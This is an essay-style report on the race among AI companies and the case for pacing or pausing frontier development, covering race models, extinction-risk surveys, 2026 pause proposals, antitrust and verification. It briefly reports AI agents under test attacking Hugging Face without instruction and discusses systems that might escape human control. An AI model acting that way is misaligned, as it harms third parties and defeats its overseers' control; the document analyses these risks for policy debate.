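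The result depends entirely on the assumption that holding back changes nothing. If waiting lowered the total chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, waiting would be worth −90, which is slightly better than joining. If catastrophe counted as a loss of a million, waiting would be better by almost 10,000. So "it is coming anyway" must be almost exactly true to justify joining a race that might kill everyone. Tan notes that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. The players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already in it. Founders of new companies are in the earlier position, since they haven't yet joined.

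### Is racing in a racer's own interest?

People who favour racing usually picture it as a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with numbers. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are mainly concerned with countries, think these numbers are wrong. The winner of a hurried race might lose control of its AI, provoke a rival into a preventive war or lack the power to dominate the losers after all. A country that races also makes it more likely that others will. These points lower the value of winning. Suppose racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, and racing together is worth 1 instead of 2. Not racing is now better if the other side also refrains,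 but racing is still better if it doesn't. Let q be the chance that the other side refrains. Refraining is better if

3q > 2.5q + (1 − q),

which means if q is above two thirds. The problem has changed from temptation to trust, and agreements and inspections can help with trust.

Some leaders of AI companies appear to see it this way. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. These remarks don't prove how either would behave, but they suggest that neither wants to race regardless of what the others do.

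### Did the careful companies make the race worse?

The critics' strongest evidence is the sequence of events. Fear of DeepMind and Google helped create OpenAI, a dispute over how OpenAI handled safety and competition contributed to the founding of Anthropic, and Musk's break with OpenAI led to xAI. Each company brought in more money and talent, and each gave the others another rival to fear. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off an incautious rush among its competitors, including Google.

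Defenders reply that companies would have raced to build AI anyway, without the people who worried about it. Google already had the money, the computers and many of the best researchers, and its staff published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, a company less concerned about extinction might have reached the same point a few years later, perhaps with fewer safety researchers. This is a serious argument, but the delay would have given researchers and governments more time, which is worth a lot if the danger is as great as the founders say.

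The disagreement comes down to a few quantities. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if one of the existing companies gets there first, c the risk if the new company does, and w the chance that the new company does. Let d be the amount by which the new company's existence raises the risk from the others. Founding it lowers the total risk only if

w × (R − c) > (1 − w) × d.

Suppose the existing companies carry a risk of 30%, the new one would carry 10%, and it has a one-in-three chance of being first. Founding it reduces the total risk if it raises the others' risk by less than 10 percentage points. If competition weakens its standards until its own risk is 20%, that limit falls to 5 points. If the Race to the Top works, the new company may lower the others' risk. With its own risk at 10%, a 5-point drop in theirs would cut the total from 30% to 20%. If it makes the others hurry and their risk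 rises by 15 points, the total rises to 33%.

Nobody knows d, even roughly, but it could be investigated. Internal documents could show whether rivals raised budgets and shortened tests because a new company had appeared. Lawsuits have already made OpenAI's early emails public, and similar records from Google would show how it reacted to OpenAI. A list of safety practices, including ones that cost money, with the dates each company adopted them would help measure influence. If rivals mostly copied cheap practices, or would have adopted them anyway, the Race to the Top has done less than Amodei believes. To assess the research benefit, somebody would have to work out which safety discoveries needed a company's most advanced model and which outsiders could have made with access to an older one.

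It is easiest to check whether a company keeps promises that require sacrifice, and the same standard should apply to every company. DeepMind's founders gave up much of their control within four years. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on aligning superintelligence but reportedly broke that promise, and it disbanded the team doing that research in 2024, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Musk warned about AI for years and then entered the race himself. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That would be good evidence if outsiders could confirm how much it gave up and what it would have done otherwise, but his word alone deserves no more weight than Altman's or Musk's.

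Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what would convince him. A company could make this promise testable by stating in advance which results would make it stop, and by letting people who don't own its shares decide whether those results had occurred.

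## Whether AI developers should slow down: from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who started his own AI company the same year. No laboratory paused, but by September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were saying that AI development should slow down.

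### Why nobody paused in 2023

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives the simplest explanation for why no laboratory paused, which is that none could be confident the others would follow. Sam Altman said at the time that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it required little of them, since it didn't ask anyone to slow down.

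Three years later, Amodei (2026) gave another reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that a pause "made little sense back then" because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or cheating. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he wrote, would have been like "performing experiments on bacteria" to understand human psychology.

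That is a fair point about laboratory research, but a pause also gives people time to build institutions. The letter called on the laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. It also called for new regulators. Such institutions take years to build, and people can start on them before any model is dangerous. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argues that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks, which is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws at first. This explains why nobody wrote detailed safety standards, but not why nobody worked out how one company could check that another had stopped. In 2026 that problem was no closer to being solved, and solving it was just as necessary.

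### What researchers say the odds are

The best-known survey on the question is by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. In late 2023 they wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16%.

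Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second risk can't be larger than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Each researcher answered only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have doubled the typical answer. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, more than half did.

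Answers that change this much with the wording of the question are weak evidence about how large the risk is. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The surveys are much better evidence that fear of extinction is common in the field.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects some well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put it at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks it is more than 10% within the next decade. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Hubinger's covers only the next decade.

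| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI Impacts survey | The same, from inability to control AI | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19% |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Hinton | Extinction | Not stated | 10% to 20% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
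| Amodei | Things going "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |

### What a stated 10% means

When an engineer says that one in ten parts will fail, the estimate usually comes from testing many parts. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, so a researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction is describing a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which they would bet if they could collect. Humanity's survival would do little to test that estimate, since it would favour 10% over 50% by only 1.8 to 1.

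The number also depends on unstated assumptions. If Hubinger thought there was an even chance of superintelligence within ten years, his 10% would imply a 20% chance of extinction if it arrived. Someone else might give 10% because they expect governments to intervene before things get too dangerous, so it would be a mistake to cite their figure as a reason for governments not to intervene.

Whether to slow down depends mostly on where the 10% comes from. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that present methods will produce a safe superintelligence, and thinks that otherwise they are certain to fail. If a year of testing would reveal four out of five such failures, and developers would stop when it did, the risk would fall from 10% to 2%. Now suppose another researcher thinks that launching any superintelligence carries a 10% chance of disaster, from causes that no test could find. A year's delay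 would then only postpone the danger. Both researchers put the risk at 10%, but only the first has given a reason to wait. Amodei is much closer to the first, because he thinks developers' choices determine the risk.

Axios reports that inside a laboratory the 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas outsiders hear a safety alarm. The outsiders have a point, because uncertainty about the figure is hardly a reason to worry less, just as nobody would board an aircraft whose chief engineer had no idea whether it would crash.

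### From an option to a request

Anthropic moved first in 2026, publishing *When AI builds itself* in June. The paper discusses how close the company was to recursive self-improvement, the process that Yudkowsky had hoped to start with a seed AI. By May, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company adopted. Its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one regular test, a model must speed up the code for training a small AI. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude's average speedup rose from about three times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. People still chose which problems to work on, and Anthropic was unsure whether current methods could ever automate that choice.

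The company concluded that the world should have the option to slow down or temporarily pause. It expected to do so itself if other leading developers did and each could verify what the others were doing. The same month, Amodei proposed that the government regulate the most capable models much as it regulates aircraft, with compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and the power to block a release. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules on June 2. The plan included "reverse federalism," which would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026).

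In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Days later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to begin pacing development yet, which probably explains why so many could sign. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior staff at Google DeepMind, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

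The public mostly learned of the subject in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger then publicly agreed with him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control, a problem Hubinger was in charge of at the company. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently.

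Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had done little damage only because the agents were not more capable. He worried that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said every company should act as if the incident had been its own.

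His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be checked.

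Only the first was a commitment by Anthropic. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are an "almost endless gold mine" for alignment research.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all responded favourably by that evening, and also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had opposed slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that the companies train their models on, so he would have had a commercial reason to object whatever he thought of the danger. The others' support is more surprising because they had commercial reasons to be cautious about agreeing, although endorsing a plan is easier than carrying it out.

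### What the companies have committed to

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. By the end of November it had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Cancelling launches alone would not be enough to slow development, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

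Amodei addressed this in the second part of his essay, on November 30, by proposing a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work among their staff. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and pace progress at the frontier as a whole. He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company had already delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay allowed it to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January.

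It is easy to confuse what Anthropic does with what it recommends.

| Subject | What Anthropic has done | What it wants from others |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Begun working with them | A law requiring them at every frontier company |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Pace of training | Delayed one model by at least six weeks | Limits across companies, then across countries |
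| Release | Paused general release of new frontier models | Government power to block unsafe models |
| A full pause | Said it would expect to join a verified one | Rivals that also stop, and a way to check |

OpenAI took a more conditional position in its endorsement of the July letter. It believed progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and hoped to contribute to work that the US government would lead. Mowshowitz also reports that Altman told a podcast OpenAI had at least partly halted its work to deal with its alignment problems. If so, this may have been a larger sacrifice than some of Anthropic's, but that is hard to judge without knowing what stopped and for how long.

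Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is substantial by that standard, but it is a small start compared with the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

### What a 14-day wait would do

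The 14-day waiting period is nearly trivial at present. If each new model takes four months to build and does much of the work on its successor, the wait makes that cycle 12% longer. It matters much more if AI shortens the cycle, because 14 days is then a larger share of it.

| Time to build each model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days |
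| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 67 days | 97 days |

A fixed wait at each step, however short, also rules out the most extreme kind of acceleration. Yudkowsky's 1996 timetable fitted infinitely many steps into three years by making each half as long as the last. If each step included a two-week wait, a thousand steps would take at least 38 years. So Amodei has some basis for saying that even a limited delay would prevent the process "from accelerating out of control".

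But a 14-day rule limits the number of steps, not their size. A company could still make 26 generations a year, and if each were twice as capable as the last by some measure, the final one would be about 34 million times as capable as the first. The older model can also keep working on research during the wait, so the true delay is shorter than the table suggests. The rule works as a checkpoint if people use the two weeks to test the new model and can extend the wait when the results are bad. If the wait always ends on the fourteenth day, the rule only slows development slightly.

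### Rivals and antitrust law

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would change "who the front-runner is" and little else. The race models predict roughly this, since a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit. It is also what every company would like to believe. As Felstead points out, each may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

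If AI companies agreed to slow down together, the agreement could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm, but they condemn a few types automatically, whatever the justification. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to limit output.

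Even a court that weighed the benefits might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. A court might treat the risk of extinction differently, since most of the potential victims aren't customers of either company. But no lawyer can promise that, and a company that lost would have to pay three times the damages.

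The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how companies arrange it. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers then stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The risk is small if each company decides for itself under public pressure, large if the companies sign a contract with each other, and somewhere in between if each signs separately with the same auditor. But a pause is credible only if companies commit themselves, notify each other and punish cheating, and the same features would prove an illegal agreement.

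Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A company can do its own safety work without that support, but agreeing with its rivals to limit the pace of development would be legally risky.

Felstead does not want a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model passed certain danger thresholds, because companies would not be conspiring if they were obeying a law. The law would also address much of the rivalry, since it would bind a company's American competitors too. In June he considered such a law unlikely in the near term. Lotz writes that calls for restrictions have grown since then and that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

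### Verification and China

An international pause would need a way to detect cheating. Anthropic thinks this is much harder than it was for missiles, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use equipment with many other purposes. Yudkowsky's treaty proposal relies on inspectors being able to find the data centres. Both can be right, because a large data centre is hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell from outside whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need access to the machines or to the people running them, which embedded evaluators are supposed to have.

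Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, adds that no pause could work without controlling the supply of chips. That would be hard, but very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the largest by far is TSMC in Taiwan, so governments would at least know where to start. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic raised these questions in June without answering them.

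Goldstein notes that Anthropic's June text never mentions China, which he considers the greatest obstacle. He expects Beijing to be interested in safeguards mainly as a way to reduce the American lead. Amodei's September essay does discuss authoritarian governments, and he wants to keep restricting their access to advanced chips while negotiating with them. By the end of November he could point to one modest result, a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

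American companies could slow down somewhat without waiting for China. If they led by nine months, they could together spend up to nine months on safety before losing the lead, and restricting China's supply of chips might lengthen it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. But once the companies had used up this lead, the United States would again have to choose between slowing down and keeping pace with China, with more powerful AI on both sides.

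In *The Race to What?* (2026), the debate teacher Stefan Bauschard questions why a lead in AI matters so much. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also count. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This is a good objection to the idea that being first is enough to make a country safe, but it is weaker against the more limited worry that a government with no independent press or courts would be less likely to admit that its AI had gone wrong.

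### Whether the companies mean it

Many people think the warnings are a sales pitch. In *Scientific American*'s *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't believe Anthropic's June text was "a genuine call to slow down". He said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The computer scientist Mark Riedl called recursive self-improvement a "hype train" in the same article. A company that says its product may soon be powerful enough to escape human control is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell its shares to the public only days before the June text.

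Anthropic's financial interest doesn't fully explain the calls to slow down, though their timing is suspicious. Hundreds of people at rival companies signed the July letter, and most had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price. Coxon gave up his job. Hubinger's remark that the company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build was unlikely to attract investors. The sceptics had a better case in June, when Anthropic had said only that it expected to slow down if other leading developers did, than in November, when it had postponed a model.

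Some people also suspect that the companies want rules that keep out competitors. Amodei's proposals only partly fit this suspicion. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company seeking protection would normally want the reverse on both points. But the risk of capture also depends on the kind of limit a bill contains. A limit on everyone's rate of progress could keep the current leader in front, and in September that was arguably Anthropic. A limit on how capable any model may be would let the others catch up, because the leader would reach it first.

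In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei may be genuinely concerned and agrees with him that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but objects that a company under that pressure can't be the one to relieve it. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarks that Amodei was very concerned, yet not concerned enough to delay selling shares. He also disputes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, because the government can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors, while METR cannot punish anyone.

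Karpf is right about the current evaluators. A company that invites them in can presumably ask them to leave, and until then they can only publish what they find. Their findings still have some value. In November, for example, METR reported that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Amodei would probably agree that publishing isn't enough, because he wants the law to require evaluators and let the government block dangerous models. He and Karpf therefore disagree mostly about the period before such a law exists, when the choice is between weak outside checks and none. The danger is that weak checks could look good enough to make the law seem unnecessary.

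### Too little, or too much

Other critics believe the companies but think they are asking for far too little. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, went through the July letter clause by clause. He called it strange to open with AI's potential to create a better future when experts put the chance that it will destroy civilization anywhere from 2% to more than 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. He also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight" would help against a superintelligence that could improve itself.

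Mowshowitz defends the letter because a blunter one would have had far fewer signatures. He is more critical of Amodei's November essay. He thinks Amodei has to believe that competent, moderately cautious engineering can make the risk acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy, but that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a race to match them would leave everyone in danger. Amodei wrote in June that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that stronger measures might then be necessary. He has not said how anyone would know when AI had reached that point, and by September he was already describing systems that might escape human control.

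People who want more restraint also disagree about what safety researchers should do. Some want them to largely abandon technical work and campaign for limits on AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports a major effort to restrain capabilities but rejects this advice, even for people who expect alignment to be difficult. That seems right, because a pause without research produces the situation Amodei described in 2023, in which nobody knows what to do with the time.

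The opposite objection is that slowing down would let people die whom AI could have saved. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI could prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that occur every day, a year's delay would result in about 62 million deaths, the same number expected from a 0.8% chance that everyone dies. So even someone who counts only people now alive should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. That is a modest reduction for anyone who puts the risk at 10% or 25%, but someone who thinks the risk is already below 0.8% could not justify a year's delay on these grounds.

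The calculation applies to a delay that stops all the benefits, and pacing might not stop them all. People could keep using existing models for medical research while developers waited to build stronger ones. In June, Amodei also suggested changes to drug regulation so that new treatments would reach patients sooner. Trials, approvals and manufacturing take years whatever the AI can do, so delaying the next model by a few months might delay many cures by less than that, and some not at all.
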